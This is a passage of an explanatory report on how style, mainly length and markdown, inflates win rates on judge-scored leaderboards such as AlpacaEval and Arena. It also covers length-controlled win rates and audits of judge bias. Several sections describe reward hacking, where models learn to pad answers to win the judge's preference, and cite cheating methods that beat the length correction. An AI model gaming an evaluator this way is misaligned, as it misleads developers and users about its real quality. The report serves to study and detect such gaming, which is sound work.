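# Inflated win rates on judge-scored leaderboards: how much of a model's gain is style

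## What a win rate measures and how style can raise it

A win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a language model's answer is preferred to a fixed opponent's. This opponent, called the baseline, is the same for every model on the leaderboard. Developers rely on win rates because most requests to a chatbot, such as writing a letter to a landlord, have no answer key. Evaluators instead compare two answers to the same request, and very often they ask another language model which is better. A model prompted to pick the better of two answers, or to score a single answer, is called a judge.

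LLM judges cost much less than human annotators, and leaderboards built on them spread fast after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By 2024, as Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues observed in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), many papers on new training methods reported little besides results from these judges. A judge's preference can depend on both an answer's substance (whether it is correct, complete, safe and suited to the request) and its style (its length, headers, bold type, lists, emoji and tone). A model can raise its win rate by changing either, and the win rate alone does not show which one changed.

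### Two leaderboards with a judge

AlpacaEval is the simpler of the two. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), it consists of 805 instructions, which its designers chose to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The model under test answers each one, and so does the baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then reads both answers in random order and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average of those probabilities:

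$$\text{win rate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

In this formula, *x* is an instruction, *z* with the subscript *m* or *b* is the answer from the model or the baseline, and *f* is the judge's probability. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%. Because the formula averages probabilities, a model can score 30% by winning clearly on three in ten instructions or by losing narrowly on nearly all of them.

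AlpacaEval began as a development tool. Its designers randomized the order of the answers but did not control for length or style, because the data they examined showed that human annotators had biases similar to the judge's. It later became a public leaderboard, and people started building models with its score in mind. Dubois and colleagues report that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways they probably could not have exploited human biases.

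Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 questions and a more elaborate procedure. The judge first writes its own answer to the question, reasons step by step, and then rates the two answers against each other on a five-point scale. It does this twice per question, with the answers in swapped positions so that any preference for the first answer cancels out, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. In the standard set-up, the baseline is GPT-4-0314, from March 2023, and the judge is GPT-4-1106-preview, the same GPT-4 Turbo model that AlpacaEval used. Newer models have long since surpassed that judge, but the design is still in use.

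Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of the Arena-Hard-Auto procedure one at a time and found that the choice of baseline and the wording of the judge's instructions mattered most. Replacing the carefully filtered questions with ones from popular non-technical forums such as AskHistorians barely changed the ranking, which is surprising for a test promoted for its hard questions. This suggests that the judge responds to qualities that carry over from one field of knowledge to another, which could include both general competence and style.

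### Arena, where people vote

Chatbot Arena started at UC Berkeley in 2023, later became LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count toward the rankings. This report calls the people who vote "voters" to distinguish them from judges.

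Arena has no baseline. Each model meets many opponents, and a raw percentage of wins would depend on which ones it happened to draw. The Bradley-Terry model gets around this by giving every model a single strength, θ, and assuming that only the difference between two strengths matters:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a predicted win rate of 50%. A logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena-Hard-Auto aggregates its judgments the same way. Giving each model a single strength is a simplification, because preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of strengths can reproduce. Such circles are one reason the choice of baseline can change a judge-scored ranking.

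Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the range of Elo ratings in chess. On the chess scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so for two scores *R*:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first at 1,527 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth at 1,507. With a 20-point lead, Gemini should win about 52.9% of the votes between the two that are not ties. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. (Arena's own post writes the formula with the natural exponential. Taken literally, that formula with strengths multiplied by 400 would give 51.2% for the 20-point lead.)

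So the top models' scores are close, and a presentation style that switched three votes in a hundred would close the gap between first place and fifth. Sampling error also matters when gaps are this small. In the worked example for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, the 95% confidence intervals of the top ten models extend 6 to 16 points to either side, though that example uses far fewer votes than the live board.

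Arena has begun to use models in its scoring, though not as judges for the main text ranking. Since July 2026, a model that Arena trained on millions of past votes can give a new model a provisional score, labelled AutoEval, which human votes then update. Arena reports that its trained model predicts voters' choices 8–10% more accurately than leading language models prompted as judges. A separate leaderboard for agents, live since June 2026, scores how they behave during tasks and uses a model judge for some of its signals.

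### Why votes and judges belong together

Judge-scored leaderboards gained credibility because their rankings resembled those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena as a "silver standard" for AlpacaEval to approximate. They report a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two, which rises to 0.98 once they adjust AlpacaEval for length. Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena across eight leading models.

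These figures show that a judge can rank models in roughly the same order as voters, but not that the voters' order reflects the substance of the answers. If voters favor polished answers, a judge that also favors them will agree with voters more often and so score better. Dubois and colleagues concede that internet users may attend to surface features more than to qualities that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy.

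Voters probably do lean that way. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a version of the ranking that holds length and formatting fixed. Even an answer's position can affect votes. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found that these votes favoured the answer on the left. It added a term to the Bradley-Terry regression to adjust for this.

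Voters can also miss factual errors. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that includes factual accuracy, after checking more than two million claims from real conversations with search agents. About 87% of the claims in its text comparisons were true, and models' accuracy scores correlated only weakly with their scores from votes. The correlation is weak partly because refusals contain no false claims but win few votes. But Arena also notes that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote while introducing errors.

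Labs can also train models to win votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that had competed on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". But while a model trains, a lab can have a judge score millions of intermediate answers, which it cannot do with human voters.

### Training on a judge's preferences

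In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The Bradley-Terry formula serves again, with a score for each answer in place of a strength for each model. The chat model then trains to write answers that score highly, under a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. AI-feedback training keeps this machinery and takes the preferences or scores from another model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a request *x*, a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻*, it minimizes

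$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic curve, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how closely the new model stays to the old one. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the start, than the rejected one. Nothing in the expression records why the judge preferred it. An answer that won because it was right and an answer that won because it had bullet points look the same to the optimizer.

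A model trained this way can therefore pick up the judge's biases along with its knowledge, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They say its most common form is exploiting writing style, especially length. Models learn to pad their answers because padding is easier to produce than better reasoning.

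Suppose a lab labels its training pairs with GPT-4 Turbo and then reports a gain on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses that GPT-4 Turbo picks, so the gain may partly measure how well the model has learned that judge's quirks. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when the labeler and the leaderboard judge are different models with similar biases.

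In a small check by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judged the same five models and ranked them in the same order. Claude 3 Opus even ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, so favouritism toward a judge's own answers apparently did not decide the order. But the judges could have agreed either because they recognize quality or because they share a bias toward presentation. A second judge is therefore useful, but a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it may have the same bias as the first.

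### The three claims inside "style exploitation"

Style exploitation is a rise in score that training obtained by shifting a model's style toward what the judge rewards, without better substance. To say that it explains a reported gain is to make three claims together:

1. The judge rewards style apart from substance.
2. Training shifted the model toward the style that the judge rewards.
3. The gain in score depends on that shift, and substance did not improve to match.

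Suppose someone asks how many tablespoons are in a US cup. One answer is "16." The other opens with a header about kitchen measurement, gives the number 16 in bold, adds four bullets on why careful measuring matters, and closes with an offer to convert other units. Both give the same correct fact, and the extra text doesn't help the person who asked.

Suppose the judge picks the padded answer eight times in ten. That shows the judge rewards style on this question, but not whether training on its preferences changed a model's style. The two answers in every training pair might have been equally long and plain, so the judge never had a chance to reward padding. Or the model might have padded its answers just as much before training. Its win rate could still rise for reasons unrelated to the judge's bias. Finding out whether the style changed requires comparing the model's answers from before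 and after training.

Suppose that before training the model gave a short, wrong answer, "12", and now it gives the padded answer with the correct number, 16. Suppose also that it changed in the same way on many other questions, and its win rate rose from 30% to 45%. Padding may have had little to do with the gain, even though the judge tends to pick padded answers and the model has learned to pad. To check, one could remove the padding from the new answers and run the comparison again. If the win rate is 44%, presentation accounted for about one point of the gain and the corrected facts for most of the rest. If it drops to 31%, nearly the whole gain depended on the longer form.

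Even the drop to 31% would not fully show that the gain came from style, because cutting text can also remove substance. In the tablespoons example, the extra lines are clearly padding. But if the person had asked how to convert a whole recipe, some of those lines might have explained the method, and the judge would have been right to prefer the longer answer. The last claim therefore has two parts. Showing that the gain depends on length supports only one of them, and the other requires a measure of substance that does not depend on the judge, such as questions with known answers.

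In real cases, usually only part of this evidence is available. Dubois and colleagues adjusted AlpacaEval for length and found that the models that lost the most places were open-source ones that had gone through RLHF. They call this "consistent with the hypothesis" that such models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. Their caution is justified, because the fall in rank shows only that these models wrote long answers and that the length helped their scores. It doesn't show how long their answers were before the tuning, or whether the tuning also made them more accurate.

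## Testing whether the judge rewards style

An experiment can show whether a judge rewards style apart from substance, and it needs no access to anyone's training run. The tester takes an answer, rewrites it so that only the presentation changes, and has the judge compare the two versions. If the substance really is the same, an unbiased judge should declare a tie or pick each version about half the time. One signed number captures the result:

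$$b = P(\text{judge picks the styled version}) - P(\text{judge picks the plain version})$$

A *b* of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the styled version always wins. Without ties, *b* = 0.4 means it wins 70% of the time.

Each pair has to appear in both orders because some judges consistently favor one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but picked one of the two positions about 69% of the time. A plain paraphrase is a useful control because any rewriting can shift a score a little. People should check that the rewrites kept the content, and some pairs should differ in substance to make sure the judge can detect such differences. Most of the tests below skip at least one of these steps.

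### Asking one model for more detail

Dubois and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on AlpacaEval. They kept the judge the same and added one sentence to the tested model's prompt, either "Answer with as much detail as possible" or a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, scores 50% without an added sentence. With the same weights, it scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail.

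Asking for detail also raised the win rates of weaker models. Claude 2.1 won 9.2% of comparisons when told to be concise and 24.4% when told to be detailed, while Mixtral 8x7B went from 13.7% to 24.6%. Without either instruction, Claude 2.1 scored 15.7% and Mixtral 18.3%, so a developer could have put Claude ahead of Mixtral without the instruction just by asking Claude to write more.

This test doesn't hold content fixed, though. The model writes a new answer each time, and a request for detail can bring in facts, examples and caveats that a reader would want. This may matter, because the weakest model in the table, Alpaca 7B, rose only from 2.0% to 2.9%. Going from concise to detailed multiplied its odds of winning by about one and a half, compared with about six for GPT-4 Turbo. Perhaps Alpaca barely lengthened its answers, or perhaps its extra words added less content. If they added less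 content, the judge was responding to more than length.

Still, for someone reading a leaderboard, the result is useful as it stands. A model can gain 14 points with no training at all, and a reported gain of that size needs some evidence that more than verbosity produced it. (Adjusting the win rate for length shrinks the swing to about 10 points.)

### Scoring style and correctness separately

Feuer and colleagues changed the judge's instructions instead. They took the Arena-Hard-Auto procedure and had the judge give a preference on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as an overall verdict, without telling it how to weigh the five. The tested models were mostly variants of Llama 3 8B with different post-training, along with several GPT models and the very weak OPT-125M. The researchers then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores.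 Averaged over four judges, the correlations were:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly give style and completeness the most weight. The 0.999 correlation between style and overall scores is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the same judge gave both scores. Two qualities measured independently almost never correlate that strongly, which suggests that the two scores measured nearly the same thing. If so, the judge's overall preference for an answer could be raising its style score.

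The range of models also inflates the correlations. Better models tend to be better at most things, so even correctness reaches 0.88. The low correlation for conciseness is more informative, because a halo effect from the overall verdict should have raised it. The judges evidently could score conciseness separately, and concise models did little better overall.

### Damaging the answers one way at a time

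A second experiment by Feuer and colleagues gets around the problem with sub-scores. They took the answers of their top-scoring model, a Llama 3 8B variant trained with DPO, altered all of them in one way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. They report the share of the original score that each change cost:

| Change to the answers | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
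| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A model with a win rate of 40% would drop to about 35% if its answers contained wrong facts, 15% if they were compressed and under 2% if they were sarcastic.

The sarcasm result is the easiest to interpret. GPT-4o mini, which rewrote the answers, had instructions not to change or remove any factual claim, so the change in tone alone seems to have eliminated nearly the whole score. Whether that is a fault in the judge is partly a matter of taste, since few people want sarcastic answers. The concision result is harder to interpret because shortening an answer that much probably removes some substance too.

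Comparing 13% with 96% is also a bit unfair. The researchers made each answer wrong by altering one salient fact, for instance turning "always" into "never", while the sarcastic rewrite changed the tone throughout. An answer with one error may still contain a lot that is right. The experiment shows large penalties for departing from a style that was already winning, but it doesn't measure what a model gains by going from ordinary prose to polished formatting.

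Feuer and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge to save money, and it isn't good at spotting errors. Norman and colleagues later tested it on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers labeled by which one is objectively correct. GPT-4o mini matched the label 68% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 96% of the time. GPT-4o mini may therefore have missed many of the planted errors rather than detecting them and giving them little weight. A current judge would probably penalize wrong facts more, but that is a guess until someone repeats the experiment with one.

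### Two audits that seem to disagree

Two audits published in 2026 appear to disagree about newer judges. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human verdicts. They correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They contrast this with much larger effects in 2023-era work, such as Wu and Aji's study of evaluation biases, and suggest that people validating a judge no longer need to focus on verbosity bias, at least with standard instructions for comparing pairs.

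*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on purpose-built pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer used markdown (headers, bullets, bold) and the other gave the same content in plain prose. In another 50, one answer padded the other to an average of 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The first two columns of figures below give the paper's bias scores, on the scale of *b*. All five judges were also among the 21, and the last column gives their length correlations from the other audit.

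| Judge | Markdown over prose (Soumik) | Longer over shorter (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

The same models appear in both audits, so better judges can't explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because Norman and colleagues did not test formatting, where Soumik found the largest effects. The rest comes from the choice of pairs. MT-Bench answers differ in accuracy, completeness and many other ways, and a preference about length matters only when those differences nearly cancel out. Soumik's pairs differ in almost nothing except length, so even a mild preference can determine the verdict.

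Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two equally good answers but ignores length whenever one answer is clearly better. Soumik's test would give it a bias of 1. If one natural pair in twenty were equally good, the correlation across natural pairs would be about 0.05 at most. With Llama's milder bias of 0.44, it would be about 0.02.

Even so, the correlations in the larger audit are oddly small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length completely would typically show a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction from sampling error alone. The 21 reported values run from 0.0004 to 0.0103. Judges that mostly agree share some of their sampling error, which could explain part of this. The way the researchers combined the two presentation orders may also have canceled a real effect. Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their one set of instructions and their one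 measure of length.

When two models on a leaderboard are close in quality, the constructed pairs are probably the better guide, because near-ties are then common. But Soumik's numbers are rough. With 50 pairs, the standard error of a bias near zero can be as large as 0.14, so Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for brevity could be chance. Results also vary with the judge's instructions. When Soumik required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's length bias went from −0.04 to +0.26, while Claude's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49. A bias measured under one prompt may therefore not hold on a leaderboard that gives the same judge a different prompt. The runs date from April to June 2025, so they don't cover the latest judges.

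A preference for markdown could be reasonable if markdown is easier to read. Soumik checked this on 30 pairs with two annotators, one of whom was the author. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73–97% for the other four judges. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large for some judges. The preference also varied by topic. Claude always picked markdown for mathematics but showed no net preference for it in creative writing. Structure may help with a calculation, which an average over topics would not show.

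The same judges preferred answers that were actually more complete. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to roughly 40% of their length, each of the five judges picked the full version at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models therefore reward length whether or not it adds substance.

### Using human preferences as the yardstick

The tests so far compare a judge with an ideal that ignores style. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compare judges with people instead. In their model, a judge's underlying score for an answer depends on how much people like it plus an adjustment for its features:

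$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma X$$

Here *X* is a feature such as length or the amount of bold text. A positive γ means that the judge rewards the feature more than people do, and a negative γ means that it rewards the feature less. The sign is easy to get backwards, but the researchers confirmed it by subtracting a measure of bold and italic text from a judge's scores. With this formatting penalized, the estimated coefficient fell from −0.26 to −1.26.

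On 5,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, all six judges in the main analysis valued length less than voters did and bold text more. Their coefficients ranged from −0.54 to −2.05 for length and from 0.25 to 0.77 for bold text. GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge, showed the same pattern in an additional test (−0.90 for length and 0.38 for bold text).

Maia Polo and colleagues contrast their length result with the work on AlpacaEval, but the two are compatible. If extra length adds three units of appeal for voters and two for the judge, γ is negative and the judge still picks the longer answer. A negative coefficient therefore doesn't rule out verbosity bias in the judge, since it may mean only that voters have more of it. It also doesn't prove that voters overrate length, because the study didn't alter the answers, and the longer ones may have been better in ways that voters noticed and judges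 missed.

### Judges that pass by noticing nothing

A judge can also look unbiased because it barely distinguishes between answers. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the judges that automated research systems use to decide which research ideas are worth pursuing. They took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and made 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for instance by adding grand claims or overconfident wording. Others changed the substance by removing content, introducing a logical flaw or adding real content.

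Their Style Bias Index subtracts a plain version's score from both the styled version's and a paraphrase's, then takes the difference. The plain version cancels out, which leaves

$$\text{SBI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|J(\text{styled}) - J(\text{paraphrase})|\,\right]$$

where *J* is the judge's score. The absolute value means that the index doesn't show whether hype helped or hurt, and random wobble in the scores counts as bias too.

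Choosing a judge by style bias alone can favor one that fails to recognize better ideas. OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review papers, scored 0.078 on the style-bias index when it also received background literature from the idea's field, but it gave the better version a higher score in 0% of the pairs that differed in substance. It gave nearly everything the same mark. Qwen3.5-4B, judging without any literature, had a much worse index of 0.780, but it recognized the better version 86% of the time and ranked plainly written strong ideas above hyped weak ones 94% of the time.

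Human annotators checked a sample of the style-only rewrites and found that about 93% preserved the scientific substance, compared with 87.5% for the version with the most hype. Even in a careful test, some of the apparent style effect may therefore come from changes in content. Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring did not reduce the average index for the four general-purpose models, which went from 0.566 to 0.581.

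### Training against a judge that passed

If a judge's biases for length and formatting are small in both answer orders, and it reliably picks the better answer when substance differs, it is reasonable to think that length and formatting explain little of the difference in win rate between answers like those in the test. These results don't yet show that it is safe to train a model on the judge's preferences.

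A bias that hardly matters in one comparison can add up over a training set. With *b* = 0.04, the longer of two equally good answers wins 52 times in 100. Over 60,000 such pairs, the longer answer would win about 2,400 more times than it lost, while chance alone would usually produce a gap of a few hundred. The training data would therefore contain a clear and consistent signal in favor of length, though training may not pick it up, since real pairs also differ in substance.

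A model can also learn styles during training that nobody tested. Soumik compared markdown with prose and tested one kind of padding. A model might instead learn to sound more certain or to flatter the user, and a small bias on bullet points doesn't show how the judge would respond to that.

The answers also change. Dubois and colleagues point out that a feature such as length may predict quality at first but stop doing so once developers optimize for the score. MT-Bench dates from 2023, before any of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on it were released, so developers cannot have trained the models that wrote its answers to score well with those judges. A model trained that way may write answers unlike any in the audit. The judge therefore needs to be tested again after the new model is trained, on that model's own answers and on restyled copies with the same content.

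## Computing a length-controlled win rate

Leaderboard readers usually can't rerun the judge on restyled answers, but AlpacaEval and many papers that use it also report a length-controlled win rate, which removes the estimated effect of length. This is an estimate of the counterfactual described by Dubois and colleagues, in which the model's answers are as long as the baseline's. AlpacaEval adopted it on 12 March 2024, according to its software documentation, *alpaca eval*.

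A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would beat the baseline if their answers were the same length. Nobody can observe this directly, because a model told to write less also writes different things. The method instead uses variation already in the data. A model writes more than the baseline on some instructions and less on others. If it wins more often where it writes more, a regression can estimate how much of its success is associated with length. Dubois and colleagues assume that a model affects the judge's verdict directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length. They aim to keep the direct effect and remove the effect of length.

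### The regression

A logistic regression predicts how likely the judge is to prefer model *m* to baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh(d)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

As in the DPO formula, σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability and 0 into 50%. The model term is a difference between two strengths, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

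In the length term, *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Tanh flattens large differences. It turns 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995, so when an answer is already much longer than the baseline's, making it even longer barely changes the term. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model are associated with length.

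The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. For example, GPT-4 Turbo might be much better at coding than at other tasks, so most models would win less often on coding instructions. The value γ describes the instruction, and ψ describes how much a model's chances of winning depend on it. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

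Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first fit it to all the models on the leaderboard together, with the difference in ψ fixed at 1, and use this fit only to estimate γ for each of the 805 instructions. They then keep those values and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. All models therefore share the same instruction difficulties, but each has its own length coefficient. With 120 models, they estimate about 1,200 numbers from nearly 97,000 verdicts. Because the second stage fits each model separately, adding a new model leaves the published scores unchanged.

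The last step is to set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and to average the predictions over the instructions:

$$\text{win rate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)\right]$$

The adjustment computes a new overall win rate from the same 805 judgments, so there is no length-controlled result for a single pair of answers.

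### A worked example

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8 and an instruction term of zero, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, which brings the sum to 0.21. The logistic function converts that to a win rate of 55%, so the model appears to beat the baseline. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the length-controlled win rate is 40%.

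A second model has the same length coefficient and a slightly better model term, −0.2, but its answers are one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Its raw (unadjusted) win rate is 31%, and its length-controlled win rate is 45%. The adjustment moves it from 24 points behind the first model to 5 points ahead, a change in order called a rank reversal.

The length adjustment removes only the advantage that the regression links to length. If φ were zero for some model, it could write answers twice as long as the baseline's and the adjustment would not lower its score. Papers sometimes describe the adjustment more loosely, as a penalty on long answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), for instance, suggests that it penalized a model whose answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a differently trained version.

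### Why it still reads as a win rate

Comparing a model with itself makes every term in the regression zero, so the predicted win rate is 50%. Swapping the model and the baseline flips the sign of every term, so the two predictions add up to 100%. The raw win rate also has both properties, and removing the length term preserves them. Most cruder corrections, such as dividing a win rate by the length of the answers, would not preserve them.

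The fitted strengths also predict a win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, including pairs the judge never compared. Dubois and colleagues use these predictions to work out what the whole leaderboard would look like with a different baseline.

The method uses a single length coefficient per model for all 805 instructions, even though extra length probably matters more when the request is for a travel plan than when it is for the name of a capital city. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, points out that an adjustment learned across all examples may not hold for new prompts, or when a system generates many answers to one prompt and picks the best.

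### Truncated answers and the length coefficient

A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the short answers would lose. An unrestricted regression would attribute those losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length, because the only answers close to the baseline's length are the good ones.

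Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4. The doctored set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. They therefore added regularization, a small penalty on large φ during fitting. The regression then attributes poor results first to the model's weakness, and only what is left over to length. This lowered the doctored set's length-controlled win rate to 12.2% and hardly affected ordinary models. That is still more than three times the raw win rate, so the defense is partial. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, later used a different kind of cheating, a constant answer irrelevant to the instructions, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

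Regularization may also leave some of the length effect in the adjusted score at the other extreme, when a model writes far more than the baseline on every instruction. In that case, tanh(*d*) is close to 1 throughout and the data contain no answers of equal length, so the regression cannot distinguish a constant advantage due to verbosity from one due to strength. The penalty on φ makes it attribute more of that advantage to strength.

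In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Mistral 7B whose answers averaged 7,506 characters, more than five times their length before training. They say they have not validated the length adjustment for answers this long.

### The leaderboard of March 2024

Dubois and colleagues show the effect on the leaderboard as it stood on 19 March 2024. These are some of the models near the top, plus one from the bottom:

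| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
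| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

The Snorkel model is a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. On the raw figures, it was second only to the baseline, 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus and 19 ahead of GPT-4-0613, a GPT-4 version from June 2023. After the adjustment, it was 10 points behind Claude 3 Opus and level with GPT-4-0613.

Whether a model gained or lost points depended mostly on whether it wrote less or more than the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which was long-winded for its time. Most of the commercial models near the top wrote between 1,000 and 1,600 characters on average, so controlling for length raised their scores. The three models in the table that wrote more than GPT-4 Turbo all lost points. Guanaco 13B wrote less than the baseline but still lost half a point. At a win rate of 3%, that loss could easily be an error in the fit, and the model fell 12 places mainly because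 scores at the bottom of the leaderboard were so close together.

*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) shows the same pattern in a table of ten training methods for Llama 3 8B, with most of the figures taken from a 2024 paper. The adjustment raised the scores of the nine models whose average answer length was below GPT-4 Turbo's 2,049. It lowered the score of the only model above that length, which was trained with a method called CPO, from 36.4% to 34.1%.

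Changing the baseline can reverse the direction of the length correction for the same set of answers. Tsai and colleagues had GPT-4o judge Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers averaged 1,873 characters, against two baselines. The adjustment raised Llama's win rate from 39.9% to 41.4% against GPT-4o, but lowered it from 67.6% to 55.2% against the much terser GPT-4-0613. The direction of the adjustment alone therefore doesn't show that a model is unusually restrained or that anyone has gamed the judge.

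This affects how to read papers that use the gap between the raw and length-controlled win rates as a sign of length exploitation. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares its method with ordinary DPO under 16 combinations of training settings. In 14 of them, the length-controlled win rate exceeded the raw one by more under AdaDPO than under DPO, which the paper takes as evidence of less length exploitation. But AdaDPO's answers were also shorter in 12 of the 16, and shorter answers widen the gap almost automatically. The comparison does suggest that length helped AdaDPO's scores less than DPO's. Comparing such gaps between models measured against different baselines would be a mistake.

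### From a fall in rank to exploitation

The Snorkel model was trained with DPO on preferences from PairRM, a small AI model that ranks answers. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) lists PairRM among the reward models that researchers use to build training data from AI feedback. Nearly all the models that lost the most places in the upper part of the leaderboard had used PairRM, as their names show. This fits Dubois and colleagues' cautious suggestion that open models had exploited the length bias.

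The leaderboard results could have other explanations. Commercial developers may have trained their models to be brief because long answers cost more to generate, which would produce the same contrast with open models. The Snorkel entry is a "best-of-16" version, which generates 16 answers to each instruction and submits the one a ranker scores highest. If the ranker tends to give long answers higher scores, this selection would make the submitted answers longer even if training had not changed the model.

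A case for exploitation would need results for the starting model and for the trained model without the selection among 16, all with the same judge and baseline. It would also help to know whether the preferred answers in the training data were longer than the rejected ones. If they were, and training raised the raw win rate much more than the length-controlled one, exploitation would be the more likely explanation, though an independent test of accuracy could change that conclusion.

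### Does the adjustment work?

Dubois and colleagues first applied the adjustment to scores from their test with requests for concise and detailed answers. It reduced the spread of a model's three scores (concise, standard and detailed), relative to their size, from 25% to 10%.

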